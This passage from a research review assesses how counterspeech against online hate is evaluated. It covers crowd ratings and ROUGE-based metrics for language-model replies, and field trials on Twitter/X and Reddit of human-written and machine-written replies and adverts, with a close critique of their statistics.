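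The researchers scored all 4,608 replies on seven indicators, most of them based on ROUGE. They measured relevance by overlap with the toxic comment, so a reply that repeated the comment word for word would get the highest score. They also gave credit for replies that differed from the unmodified model's, whether or not they were better. They combined the indicators into one ranking and chose seven versions for people to rate: the unmodified model and the highest- and lowest-ranked versions from each of three groups. The groups were versions adapted to the community or conversation, versions personalised to the author, and versions that were both.

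Crowdworkers rated 20 typical replies from each version. One group of 2,444 saw only the toxic comment and the reply, and a second group of 2,353 also saw the community's name, the previous comment and a summary of the commenter. Both groups rated each reply's relevance, truthfulness and suitability as counterspeech. They also rated whether it seemed machine-written, whether it would persuade the commenter to return civilly, and whether it would steer the conversation back to civility.

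The seven versions form 21 pairs. The two groups of raters put 17 of these pairs in the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.62). The automatic ranking matched the first group's order on 10 pairs (τ = −0.05) and the second group's on 6 (τ = −0.43). When Cima and colleagues replaced ROUGE with BERTScore, the automatic ranking matched the second group's order on only 3 pairs (τ = −0.71).

Seven versions are too few to show that people prefer replies that score worse on these indicators. If two rankings of seven items were unrelated, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.43 would still occur about 24% of the time. For −0.71 the figure is about 3%, but that was one of six comparisons. The raters also preferred all three versions without fine-tuning to all four with it, so most of the negative correlation may come from that difference. The experiment does show that the indicators did not help identify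 the replies people preferred.

Two of the seven versions illustrate the problem. Both received the toxic comment, the earlier comments and the author's history. The only difference was that one had been fine-tuned on MultiCONAN and ordinary Reddit conversations.

| Measure | Prompt only | Prompt and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the toxic comment ("relevance") | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Diversity of replies | 0.62 | 0.85 |
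| Readability | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Difference from the unmodified model | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Word overlap with the author's past comments | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Similarity to the author's writing style | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Average length in tokens | 74 | 17 |
| Replies with no marker of moderation | 0% | 90.6% |

The combined ranking put the fine-tuned version at the top of its group and the other version at the bottom, but human raters reversed that order. In 90.6% of cases, the fine-tuned version's reply did not resemble a moderator's intervention: it had no instruction addressed to "you", no appeal to a norm and no opening command. In reply to a comment mocking "red tide" as a political slogan, it wrote, "I think it's more about the color than anything else."

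The 90.6% figure overstates the failure if the replies are judged as counterspeech in general. Cima and colleagues had told the model that it was a subreddit moderator, and they checked its replies for a moderator's language. The stranger's reply in the housing thread would probably fail this test, because the stranger argues with the man without telling him how to behave. The replies in MultiCONAN argue in the same way, and after fine-tuning on that dataset alone, 82.8% of the model's replies had no marker. Still, raters generally found the replies without markers less suitable as counterspeech.

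The human ratings would also be a risky reward. About 90% of the replies from versions without fine-tuning contained a stock moderating phrase. Raters suspected these replies of being machine-written more than the others, but still rated them higher. A model trained on such ratings would probably learn to ask everyone to keep things respectful, the kind of stock reply that earlier reinforcement learning produced under a different reward.

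Individual raters also barely agreed. Krippendorff's α, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.004 across all questions and was 0.002 for persuading the author. Each reply had about 244 raters in the first group, so the averages still contain some information. If α is treated as the correlation between two raters' scores, a standard formula puts the reliability of those averages at about a third, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to compare versions, which have 20 replies each, but far too low to tell which of two replies is better. Older raters also gave lower persuasiveness scores, so the reward would depend on the raters' ages.

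### From perceived to measured persuasion

The crowdworkers were guessing how a reply would affect somebody else. Their guesses are ratings of perceived persuasiveness, which is much cheaper to collect than measured persuasion, the change that a message causes in a randomised experiment. In *Examining the Longitudinal Relationship between Perceived and Actual Message Effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson O'Shea and colleagues studied the link between the two by randomly assigning 1,514 US adolescents to watch anti-vaping adverts or control videos. At each of three visits over three weeks, they watched videos and answered a survey.

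Health campaigns have used ratings for years to choose between draft messages. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe collected 151 comparisons in which researchers had both ratings of two messages and measurements of how well each persuaded. The higher-rated message was more persuasive in 58% of them. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and with 151 comparisons the difference could be chance.

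Researchers who use these ratings objected. Joseph Cappella replied that the ratings are a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Noar, Barker and Yzer pointed out that the studies differ widely in their measures and designs, and called for more research. Defenders also cite correlations such as the one of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, reported in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results.

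A correlation between ratings and attitudes usually shows only that people who rate a message highly also tend to hold the attitude it promotes, perhaps because they were sympathetic to begin with. A developer needs to know whether the message with the higher average rating changes more minds, which it may not.

Suppose three people read reply A. They rate it 3, 4 and 5, and their attitudes to refugees improve by 1, 2 and 3 points. Three others read reply B, rate it 2, 3 and 4, and improve by 2, 3 and 4 points. Across all six people, the correlation between rating and improvement is 0.45, slightly higher than in the meta-analysis. Yet A has the higher average rating (4 against 3) and the smaller average improvement (2 points against 3), so a generator rewarded with these ratings would learn to write more replies like A.

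O'Keefe's 58% deserves more weight than the correlations because it directly concerns the choice between messages. But it may be too low, because experiments can also rank two messages in the wrong order. If the experiments had identified the better message only 75% of the time, ratings that were right 66% of the time would appear right 58% of the time.

Such mistakes are likely because messages differ so little in persuasiveness. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 writing choices, such as telling a story or presenting both sides. The average differences in persuasiveness were small, and writers could not count on one option to work better even under specified conditions. These choices concern a message's form, but a generator can also vary what it argues.

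Small differences in effect between replies also limit how much a developer gains by choosing the better one. If two replies differ by 0.1 standard deviations, always picking the better one gains 0.05 over picking at random, while picking the higher-rated one, at 58% accuracy, gains 0.008. Training can accumulate many small gains, but only if more effective replies still tend to get higher ratings once the generator is being trained to maximize them.

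Most of this evidence comes from health messages, where raters often belong to the audience. Counterspeech raters have a harder task because they are outsiders to the argument. In a field trial on X reported in 2024, machine-written replies tailored to the hateful post backfired, while a generic warning reduced hate. By contrast, the crowdworkers who rated the Llama 2 replies judged some context-aware ones more persuasive than generic ones.

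### Who does the judging

Researchers seldom check whether people's ratings match what counterspeech achieves in use. In 2024, *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* identified only one study that had focused on extrinsic evaluation, which tests a system by what it achieves in use. The 2026 review by Cosola and colleagues names three studies out of 45 that assessed counterspeech in real-world settings. The review included only studies that involved people in some way, so the share among all studies of counterspeech generators is probably lower.

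People from the groups under attack seldom take part in evaluation. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, reviewed 74 language-processing studies of counterspeech. In 26 of them, the researchers or other academics annotated or evaluated the replies. Some of these studies call these evaluators "experts", a term others use only for staff of charities that deal with online abuse. Nearly half of the 74 studies took their hateful posts or replies from an existing dataset, and about 43% did not specify which group the hate targeted.

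Dinkar and colleagues also ran focus groups with five charities that work on violence against women and abuse online. Before deciding how to answer a post, participants wanted to know how old it was, how many people had seen it, how many followers its author had and how well the author knew the victim. Two groups would use sarcasm or shaming against an author with a large following, but a gentler tone with a young person at risk of radicalisation. Existing counterspeech datasets don't record this information, so model judges and crowdworkers who see only a post and a reply can't take it into account.

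Some charities have a strict policy of never engaging with a post's author. Participants also pointed out that answering an old post can bring it new attention. In such cases it may be best not to reply, but a rater asked to score a reply from 1 to 5 cannot record that.

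## Field experiments with messages written by people

Researchers have sent messages to people who post hate and recorded what they posted afterwards. Ratings of counterspeech can't measure this behavior. The trials in this section all ran on Twitter, now X, between 2015 and 2024, and people wrote all the messages. The evidence is strongest for people who posted hate and limited for bystanders, and none of the trials measured how targets felt.

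### The same words from different accounts

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, tested whether the effect of a rebuke depends on who delivers it. In August and September 2015, he searched Twitter for people who had aimed a slur against Black people at another user. He kept those who appeared to be adult white men, dropped anyone who seemed to be joking with a friend, and required that at least 3% of each man's recent tweets contain an offensive word. He randomly assigned the remaining 242 men to a control group or to one of four groups whose members each received a reply within a day.

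Every reply opened with "Hey man" and reminded the recipient that such harassment hurts real people. The replies differed only in the account that sent them. The account's name and cartoon picture suggested either a white man or a Black man. Some accounts had at most 10 followers, and others had between 500 and 550, which Munger had bought.

Replies from the white account with more followers were the only ones that clearly reduced use of the slur. Compared with the control group, the 50 men who received them used it 0.26 fewer times a day in the first week, 0.16 fewer over two weeks and 0.11 fewer over a month. Munger estimates that the 50 men used it 186 fewer times in total over the month. These reductions were statistically significant, but the effect was no longer significant after two months. The other three accounts produced smaller reductions, none of them significant. With about 50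 men in each group, the estimates are imprecise, and a significant result for one account doesn't prove that it worked better than the other three.

Still, a reward computed only from a reply's text would give all four versions the same score. If Munger's result holds, that score would omit a factor that determines whether the reply works at all.

Some replies may have backfired. Among the 84 men whose profiles showed a real name or photograph, replies from the Black account with few followers increased use of the slur by 0.28 times a day in the first week. Munger had expected these men to respond most to a rebuke. If they were spread evenly across the five groups, only about 17 of them received these replies. Munger urges caution in generalising from the result.

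Munger measured the outcome by counting how often the men used a single slur. This count leaves out hostility expressed in other ways, and it includes slurs aimed at the account that sent the rebuke. About 30% of the men replied to the rebuke. Munger also treated men whose accounts were no longer visible as having stopped using the slur. Some had deleted their accounts or made them private, and Twitter may have banned others, so a ban could count as an improvement. When he assumed instead that these men had kept using the slur as before, the estimated effects were only slightly smaller.

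### Shared faith and an endorsement

Siegel and Badaan (2020), in *#No2Sectarianism*, varied both the content of a message and the authority behind it. In February 2018 they studied 957 users across the Arab world who had posted slurs against Shia Muslims, about two thirds of whom lived in the Gulf states. A fictional account named Mohammed Ahmed sent each user one of five messages against sectarian language, or sent nothing. One message made no appeal to a shared identity, one appealed to a common Arab identity and one to a common religious identity. The other two added an endorsement from elites to the Arab and religious appeals.

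Siegel and Badaan compared the number of tweets containing anti-Shia slurs in matching periods before and after the message. Only the religious appeal with an endorsement had a consistent effect.

| Period | Average count before, all users | Effect of the endorsed religious appeal (95% confidence interval) | Reduction after adjusting for each user's earlier count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.78 | −0.95 (−1.41 to −0.48) | 60% |
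| Days 2–7 | 2.02 | −1.63 (−2.76 to −0.49) | 71% |
| Days 8–14 | 2.82 | −2.82 (−4.42 to −1.22) | 52% |
| Days 15–30 | 4.93 | −6.41 (−10.06 to −2.75) | 75% |

The unadjusted effects are too large to take at face value. On the first day, the group that received this message posted 0.93 fewer such tweets per person than before. Nobody can post fewer than zero, so the group must have averaged at least 0.93 beforehand, compared with 0.78 for the whole sample. A group that starts unusually high by chance tends to fall back even without a message. The last column comes from a second model that reduces this problem by adjusting for each user's earlier posting. The reductions in that column are still between 52% and 75%.

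By the last period, 162 of the 957 accounts had been deleted or suspended. If those accounts are counted as posting no slurs, the effect for days 15 to 30 falls from 6.4 tweets to 5.2, so missing accounts don't explain the result. The effect was clear among users in the Gulf but never significant among the much smaller group in Yemen, Syria and Iraq. People living through a sectarian war may be harder to persuade, or the group, with fewer than 200 users, may have been too small to show an effect.

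The message with no appeal to identity reduced tweets containing slurs by 0.88 on the first day among users who followed relatively few people posting anti-Shia content, but increased them by 0.64 among users who followed more such people. This is one of many comparisons in the study, so the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, a developer would need to know whom a user follows to predict whether a reply will help.

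Siegel and Badaan counted tweets containing any of several slurs, so, like Munger, they missed hostility expressed in other words. They suggest that religious leaders can influence behaviour by signalling what is acceptable, but someone who stops using a slur because a leader disapproves may still hold the same views.

### Empathy, humour and warnings

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, compared three strategies that charities already used in their counterspeech campaigns. They randomly assigned 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages to a control group or to replies based on empathy, humour or a warning of consequences.

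The Immigration Policy Lab led the trial, and its summary, *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, gives an example of the empathetic reply: "Your post is very painful for Jewish people to read". The warnings told the post's author that family, friends and colleagues could see it.

Messages that appealed to empathy increased deletion of the original post by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced new xenophobic posts over the next four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations. Messages that used humour or warnings had no consistent effect on either outcome.

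The Immigration Policy Lab reports that users who received empathetic replies posted around a third fewer xenophobic tweets than the control group. This can be consistent with an effect of only 0.1 standard deviations. If a third of the average equals 0.1 standard deviations, the standard deviation is more than three times the average, which happens when a few people write a large share of the hateful posts. The average then depends heavily on what the most prolific users do.

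The estimate for new posts is also near the limit of what a trial of this size can detect. If the four groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.15 standard deviations. Adjusting for earlier behaviour can narrow that margin, but the evidence for an effect on deletion is still stronger than the evidence for an effect on new posts.

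Some of the fall in hateful posts may have come from people posting less overall. The same team later described a silencing effect in this trial and measured total tweets in its next trial to check for the effect again.

### Asking the author to change perspective

The next trial tested what kind of empathy works. Between November 2021 and January 2022, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, replied to xenophobic tweets from users who were probably in the United States. The analysis covers 2,102 authors, one tweet each. Of these, 632 received no reply, and the others received one of four kinds:

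- Traditional perspective-taking asked the author to imagine being a member of the group and reading the tweet.
- Analogical perspective-taking asked him to recall being attacked on Twitter himself and said that the people he had insulted must feel the same.
- Perspective-getting reported the experience of a friend or colleague from the group, who had received tweets like his and found that "they hurt every time".
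- Disapproval acknowledged his anger but told him not to use such language.

The researchers sent the replies by hand from six accounts with about 900 bought followers each. The profile pictures showed distant figures from behind, so they gave no hint of race or gender. After four weeks, the researchers compared the control group with the users who received replies, pooling the three perspective-based strategies.

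| Outcome | No reply | Disapproval | Perspective-based replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who deleted the tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Xenophobic share of the author's later tweets | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Likes on the original tweet | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Retweets of the original tweet | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The evidence is strongest for deletion. Perspective-based replies raised the deletion rate for hateful tweets by 3.6 percentage points (0.14 standard deviations, p = 0.003), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 6.0 points. At 3.6 points, volunteers would have to write about 28 replies to get one more hateful tweet deleted, with a range of about 17 to more than 80 across the interval.

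The share of later tweets that were xenophobic was half as large after either kind of reply, but neither difference was statistically significant. The estimated reduction from perspective-based replies was 0.08 standard deviations, close to the 0.1 found in the 2021 trial. This time, Gennaro and colleagues found little evidence that replies reduced how much recipients tweeted overall.

The data on likes are rare field evidence about bystanders. Tweets that received a perspective-based reply collected about one fewer like on average (p = 0.04, or 0.08 after correction for testing several outcomes). Part of this drop comes from deletions, because the researchers scored likes and retweets as zero for deleted tweets. That part is probably small, since the tweets deleted because of a reply would account for only about 0.07 of the missing like if they would otherwise have collected a typical two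 likes each. Bystanders may have held back because somebody had objected, though the statistical evidence is weaker than for deletion. The fall in retweets was not significant.

The researchers also could not establish which strategy was best. They had predicted that perspective-getting would do best, as similar messages had in the earlier trial. Analogical perspective-taking did slightly better on several outcomes, but its differences from the other strategies, including plain disapproval, were not significant. A developer could not use these results to justify a reward that scores one kind of empathy above another, or empathy above plain disapproval.

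Users who received counterspeech sent 418 replies to it. The researchers classed 13 as apologetic and 225 as neutral. In the other 180, users repeated the xenophobia or attacked the account that had replied to them. No strategy clearly provoked more of these hostile replies than the others. Earlier researchers trained a generator using a score based on the civility of the conversation that follows counterspeech. Hostile replies would lower such a score, even in a trial where counterspeech increased deletion of xenophobic posts.

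The researchers counted a later tweet as xenophobic if it contained a word from a list and scored high on Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. Both tests would miss hostility expressed in polite language. The analysis also excludes 339 authors whose accounts or data became unavailable, including 253 whom Twitter suspended. These authors may well have been among the most hateful. Including the missing authors with an assumed outcome gave similar estimates, but nobody knows what they would have posted.

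### Adverts that arrive before the hate

Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, tested a way to prevent hateful posts rather than reply to them once someone notices them. They ran an advertising campaign against ethnic hate in Nigeria, showing people the same message whether or not they had just posted anything hateful. The study is therefore evidence about repeated public messaging, and provides little evidence about how to word a reply to a particular post.

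The 73,136 people in the analysis had each posted, reposted or liked at least two posts that a classifier marked as ethnic hate. The researchers checked 50 eligible users by hand and found that about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate. The median user posted or reposted 133 times a month, including less than one hateful post.

For 20 weeks from November 2023, people in the treatment group could see a 42-second video in their feeds. In the video, seven Nigerian celebrities from several ethnic groups asked viewers to "stop posting hate to other ethnic groups", said that such posts contribute to violence, and called for respect. X's advertising system showed the video to 17,650 people, or 45.8% of those assigned to receive it, an average of about 52 times each.

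Hateful posts, including reposts, fell by 2.5% in the whole group assigned to the adverts (p = 0.032, 95% confidence interval about 0.2% to 4.9%). Dividing this fall by the share of people reached gives a fall of 5.5% among those who were shown the video, if the campaign had no effect on the others.

These percentages apply to the number of hateful posts plus one, because the researchers took logarithms and many users had months with no hateful posts. For somebody with four hateful posts a month, being assigned to the adverts meant about one fewer hateful post every eight months. That effect is tiny for one person, but a campaign can reach many people. This campaign cost about $7,500 a month.

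#### Less hate, or less of everything

Total posting fell by 4.6%, more than hateful posting did, but the difference was not significant. Part of the difference arises because the calculation adds one to each count, which barely changes a count of hundreds of ordinary posts but greatly changes a count of one or two hateful ones. For the median user, a 2.5% fall in the adjusted count means about 5% fewer hateful posts, similar to the fall in total posting. With or without accounting for this, the share of posts that were hateful did not clearly fall.

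The adverts may have persuaded people to post less hate, or seeing celebrities reprimand them 52 times may have made X less pleasant to use. The control group saw no campaign video, so the trial did not compare this message with an equally frequent advert about something else.

The effect was significant among users whose share of hateful posts had been below the median (−3.2%, p = 0.017) but not among those above it (−1.9%, p = 0.29). The two estimates are well within each other's margin of error, so the trial shows an average effect but not whether the message worked better on one group than the other. Hateful posts that users had written themselves fell more among the more hateful users (2.0%) than among the less hateful (0.7%), though neither fall was significant.

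Another doubt is that some differences between the two groups appeared before the campaign began. In a check of the preceding six months, the differences were close to zero for at least the first four, but some turned slightly negative in the last two. Jahani and colleagues attribute this to people deleting recent posts after seeing the adverts, but a chance difference that was already developing would look similar. The main estimates changed little when the researchers used other baseline periods, although the fall in hateful posts was just short of significance with one of them (p = 0.06).

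#### What the 75% measures

Jahani and colleagues report that about 75% of the effect lasted through the four months after the campaign. For everyone in the trial, they calculated how much the person's hateful posting had changed during the campaign and measured how well that predicted the person's change afterwards. People kept about three quarters of their initial change. The figure doesn't come from comparing the treatment and control groups in those four months.

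The method has more statistical power than comparing the groups directly, but it assumes that a change caused by an advert lasts as long as any other change. If a man posts less hate one winter because he has a new job, and he still has the job in summer, he contributes to a high persistence figure even if he never saw the video. People's habits are fairly stable, so the method could give a figure near 75% for a campaign that had no effect. The figure's extremely small p-value shows only that behaviour in one period predicts behaviour in the next, not that the adverts had an effect four months later.

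#### From one percentage point to half the reposts

The researchers found a fall of roughly 53% in hateful reposts for 400 accounts outside the trial. Before the campaign, participants had made at least 37% of the reposts each of these accounts received. Because the researchers had assigned participants at random, some accounts happened to have more of their audience in the treatment group than others.

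They compared the 400 accounts and found that each extra percentage point of the audience assigned to the adverts was associated with 2.9% fewer hateful reposts by participants (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 5.4%). Among people outside the experiment, the reduction was 2.1% and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.075). They then scaled the one-point effect up to the full share of the audience in the treatment group.

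If each point removes 2.9% of the reposts that remain, 26 points remove about 53%. An exposure of that size is plausible, since about half of the participants were in the treatment group. But the calculation assumes that the 26th point has the same effect as the first, and the accounts were chosen because participants made up so much of their audience, so few if any provide data on zero exposure, the baseline for the 53% figure. Compounded over 26 points, the confidence interval for the effect of one point becomes about 13% to 76%. When the researchers gave hateful posts more weight in measuring exposure, the effect of one point shrank to 0.9% and was no longer significant.

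The 53% is also hard to reconcile with the direct effect, since people assigned to the adverts cut their own hateful reposts by only 2.6%. If they supplied a quarter of an account's reposts, that cut would reduce the account's total by less than 1%. Jahani and colleagues suggest that X's ranking system caused the rest of the effect by showing posts to fewer people once those posts attracted fewer reposts. They could not observe the ranking system, but they tested one rival explanation, that chains of reposts had broken when treated people dropped out of them, and found no sign of it.

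Part of the indirect effect may well be real, because it was absent in test periods before the campaign and the 400 accounts didn't change how much they posted. If so, a reward based only on the recipient's own behaviour would miss much of a message's benefit. But the 53% figure is an extrapolation, so it isn't a reliable estimate of what such a campaign achieves.

### How far the trials agree

Larger trials have tended to find smaller effects on later hateful posts.

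| Trial | People analysed | Message with the clearest effect | Later hateful posts, compared with no message | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munger | 242 | Rebuke from a white account with over 500 followers | 0.11 fewer slurs a day over a month | No clear effect after two months |
| Siegel and Badaan | 957 | Religious appeal with an endorsement | 52% to 75% fewer tweets with slurs | 30 days |
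| Hangartner and colleagues | 1,350 | Empathy | About a third fewer | Four weeks |
| Gennaro and colleagues | 2,102 | Perspective-based replies | 0.3% of tweets against 0.6%, not significant | Four weeks |
| Jahani and colleagues | 73,136 | Celebrity video | 2.5% fewer | Four months after the campaign |

One reason is that a small trial can reach significance only if its estimate is large, so the significant results of small trials tend to be overestimates. Another is that the trials tested different interventions on different people. The men in Munger's trial had just used a slur against somebody and got a personal reply, whereas most of the Nigerian users rarely posted hate and saw an advert. The table doesn't show how much each reason contributes. A developer planning to measure the effect of machine-written replies should still expect a result closer to those in the lower rows than to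 Siegel and Badaan's 75%.

The two trials that varied the sender suggest that it matters. Messages worked only when the sender had followers and shared the recipient's race in one trial, and only when elites endorsed the message in the other. But in the 2025 trial, anonymous silhouette accounts got tweets deleted with no visible sign of status except bought followers. The Nigerian trial had no version without celebrities, so it can't show what they added.

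Empathy has the best record of the strategies in these trials, but the evidence for it is limited. It beat humour and warnings in the 2021 trial but did not clearly beat disapproval in the next one. In a later field trial, with replies written by a language model, warnings ranked above empathy. A reward based only on empathetic language would therefore rely on a finding that has not held up consistently.

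Evidence that effects last is weaker still. Of these researchers, only Munger followed people who had written hateful posts for two months after a single reply, and the effect had gone by then. Siegel and Badaan saw no fading within 30 days. Researchers in the other two trials of replies stopped measuring at four weeks.

### Targets and violence

None of the researchers asked the people under attack whether a reply had helped. Deletion is an imperfect measure of this, because the nurse in the housing thread may read a comment before its author deletes it. In these trials, a reply could come up to a day after the post. She may also read the argument that follows. Replies got 3.6 more tweets deleted per hundred, but most of the others stayed up, some with a new insult underneath. Researchers would have to ask her whether she prefers that to no reply, because counts of the author's posts don't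 measure it.

The trials can't show an effect on violence either. Müller and Schwarz could link online hate to attacks on refugees because they compared places, and police record where an attack happens. In these trials, researchers randomised individual Twitter users or groups of users scattered across whole countries, and their data don't link assaults to the attackers' accounts. A trial of counterspeech against violence would have to randomise towns or regions, and it would need a great many because attacks are rare in most of them.

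## Field experiments with replies written by machines

A program can answer far more hateful posts than volunteers can, so even a small effect per reply could matter. Between 2019 and 2024, four teams tested machine-written messages on live platforms. One team's bot assembled replies from ready-made phrases and seemed to reduce personal attacks, but the study was not fully randomised. The other three teams used language models, and none has shown that its messages made people post less hate.

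### A bot made of ready-made phrases

Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence against hate*, ran a bot for about six months in two Reddit communities, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk. When software detected a personal attack, the bot waited three to six minutes, then replied to the attacker. It built each reply by choosing a greeting and some sentence parts at random, without a language model. The account posed as an ordinary male user.

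The 454 users in the analysis each received one of three kinds of message. Disapproval messages expressed sympathy for the attacker's feelings and then asked for kinder language. Norm messages praised respectful discussion in general. Empathy messages reminded the attacker that there were people "on the other side of the screen".

The researchers measured the share of each user's comments that were personal attacks in the 60 days before and after. It fell from 2.3% to 1.7% after disapproval, from 2.1% to 1.4% after norm messages and from 2.5% to 2.0% after empathy. Among 437 control users from other Reddit communities, it rose from 1.9% to 2.0%. The three changes all differed significantly from the control group's, but not from one another.

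The way the researchers chose users probably exaggerates the effect. The bot replied within minutes of an attack, so the "before" period of every treated user presumably ended with an attack. If a user wrote 150 comments in that period, one attack adds about 0.7 percentage points to the share of comments that were attacks, as much as the largest fall in the study. For control users, the researchers picked the dividing date at random. Those users also needed at least one attack in the earlier period, and their share did not fall afterwards, so this problem may not explain the whole result, although the control users were different people in different communities.

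Bilewicz and colleagues also kept only users who commented at least as often after the dividing date as before it. This prevents users who went silent from counting as successes, but it also excludes people based on what they did after the reply. If the bot drove away some of the most aggressive users, the treated group would look less aggressive without them.

*AI Policy and Practice*, Tempska's slide presentation from Samurai Labs, the company that built the bot, reports how common attacks were across r/MensRights as a whole. These figures are the closest thing to published results from a deployment. Attacks made up 0.90% of comments in the first three months of 2019 and 0.73% from June to September, when the bot was fully active. Anything else that changed in the community that year would also affect these figures. Users took eight months to expose the bot, and by then some had thanked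 it and someone had nominated it for moderator.

The bot also responded to personal attacks, which are not the same as hate speech. In the housing thread, calling the stranger an idiot would count as a personal attack, but calling refugees parasites might not, because it insults nobody in the conversation.

### Fewer likes for each view

Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, used GPT-4 to answer Polish posts on X that attacked Ukrainian refugees. For nearly four weeks in August and September 2023, their software searched for such posts four times a day and randomly assigned each one to receive a reply or none. GPT-4 wrote replies of up to 200 characters, drawing on 23 articles that the researchers had checked. Each reply cost about five cents, and a person had to approve it. The account had no followers and was labelled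 as a bot in its profile. The final sample had 753 posts that received a reply and 729 that did not.

For each hateful post, they divided the likes it gained by the views it gained, then averaged these ratios. They did the same for replies from other users, leaving out the bot's own.

| Hateful posts included | Likes per 100 views, no bot reply | Likes per 100 views, bot reply | Replies per 100 views, no bot reply | Replies per 100 views, bot reply |
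|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts, at least 10 new views | 3.46 | 2.66 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Original posts, at least 100 new views | 3.65 | 3.37 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Posts replying to others, at least 10 new views | 3.31 | 3.62 | 0.28 | 1.34 |
| Posts replying to others, at least 100 new views | 3.79 | 3.19 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Podolak and colleagues emphasise the top row, where the like rate was 23% lower with a bot reply (p = 0.027). The other three differences in like rate were not significant. The reported p-values are consistent with a one-sided test for a fall, and a two-sided test would give about 0.054 for the top row. The average also gives a post with ten views the same weight as one with ten thousand. Among original posts with at least 100 new views, the like rate was only 8% lower.

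The two groups were not fully comparable either. In both, people removed posts that the software had wrongly marked as hateful. In the treated group, they also removed 168 posts because GPT-4's reply was off-topic, false or otherwise unsuitable, while the matching posts stayed in the control group. GPT-4 often went off-topic when a post relied on a video, an image or a link, so the control group probably kept more posts of that kind. If those posts attract more likes, the like rate would differ between the groups even if the replies had no effect. The 168 rejected replies were 16% of those GPT-4 wrote to posts that were actually hateful, which is a high failure rate for a system running unsupervised.

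Likes per view can fall while more people see and like a hateful post, so even a reliable fall would not mean less hate. Suppose a post would have had 1,000 views and 35 likes, but a reply starts an argument that brings it to 1,500 views and 40 likes. The like rate falls from 3.5% to 2.7%, about as much as in the trial. The median original post in the trial gained slightly fewer views with a bot reply than without (78 against 87.5), so there is no sign that this happened, but the uneven screening makes that comparison unreliable too.

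Fewer views would be a benefit, but a post can lose views because X's ranking system shows it to fewer people, even if its author keeps writing the same things. Podolak and colleagues did not record what authors posted next, so their trial provides no evidence on whether the replies changed what authors wrote.

Among posts with at least ten new views, other people's replies per view more than doubled under original posts and rose almost fivefold under posts that were themselves replies. This rise is harder to interpret because the replies might have come from bystanders joining in against the hate or from the posts' authors insulting the bot. Podolak and colleagues suspect that many came from the posts' authors or from people already following the discussion, but they did not analyse the content of the replies.

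### Tailored and generic replies on X

In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) measured what users did after posting hate speech on X. Between 7 June and 26 July 2024, they searched for posts containing words from a list, checked by hand that the posts were hateful, and randomly assigned the users who wrote them to a control group or to one of four kinds of reply. They recruited 2,778 users and analysed 2,664, excluding 99 whose accounts became private or were suspended and 15 who opted out.

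Half of the replies were generic, drawn from five fixed messages that appealed to empathy and five that warned of consequences, such as "Employers, family members, and friends may see what you post online". Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the other half. The researchers instructed it to respond to the particular post in 30 to 40 words, using either empathy or a warning. The replies came from human-controlled accounts that looked like those of ordinary users.

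After two weeks, the researchers checked whether the author had deleted the post. They also collected up to 100 of the author's most recent posts from those two weeks and counted the ones that a classifier marked as hateful. They used Perspective to compare the average toxicity of the author's posts before and after the reply.

| Group | Authors who deleted the post | Later hateful posts per author | Change in toxicity |
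|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Tailored warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

Generic warnings had the best results on all three outcomes. After adjusting for authors' earlier behaviour and account details, Bär and colleagues estimate that these warnings reduced later hateful posts by 1.03 per author (p = 0.022), or about 11% (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 21%). The increase in deletion was not statistically significant.

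Authors who received a reply with tailored empathy were 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete their hateful post than the control group, who received no reply (p = 0.0345). None of the four kinds of reply significantly changed toxicity compared with the control group.

The result for tailored empathy depends heavily on which outcome is measured. Users who received it deleted fewer posts than the control group and became more toxic, but they wrote 0.89 fewer hateful posts on average, almost as large a drop as after a generic warning. The differences in later posts and toxicity were not significant. If all three differences were real, rewarding deletion would teach a model to avoid empathetic replies, while rewarding a drop in later hateful posts would teach it to write more of these replies.

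#### Did the tailored replies backfire?

The evidence that replies backfire, meaning that they leave things worse than no reply would have, is weak. Bär and colleagues compared four kinds of reply with the control group on three outcomes, making twelve comparisons. If no reply had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 46% chance of at least one reaching p < 0.05. A standard correction for twelve tests would require a p-value below about 0.004, and neither the benefit of generic warnings nor the harm from tailored empathy meets that threshold.

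The groups were also small, at about 530 authors each. If they were equal in size, about 38 authors in the control group deleted their post, compared with about 20 in the tailored empathy group, so the evidence that these replies reduced deletion is a difference of about 18 people.

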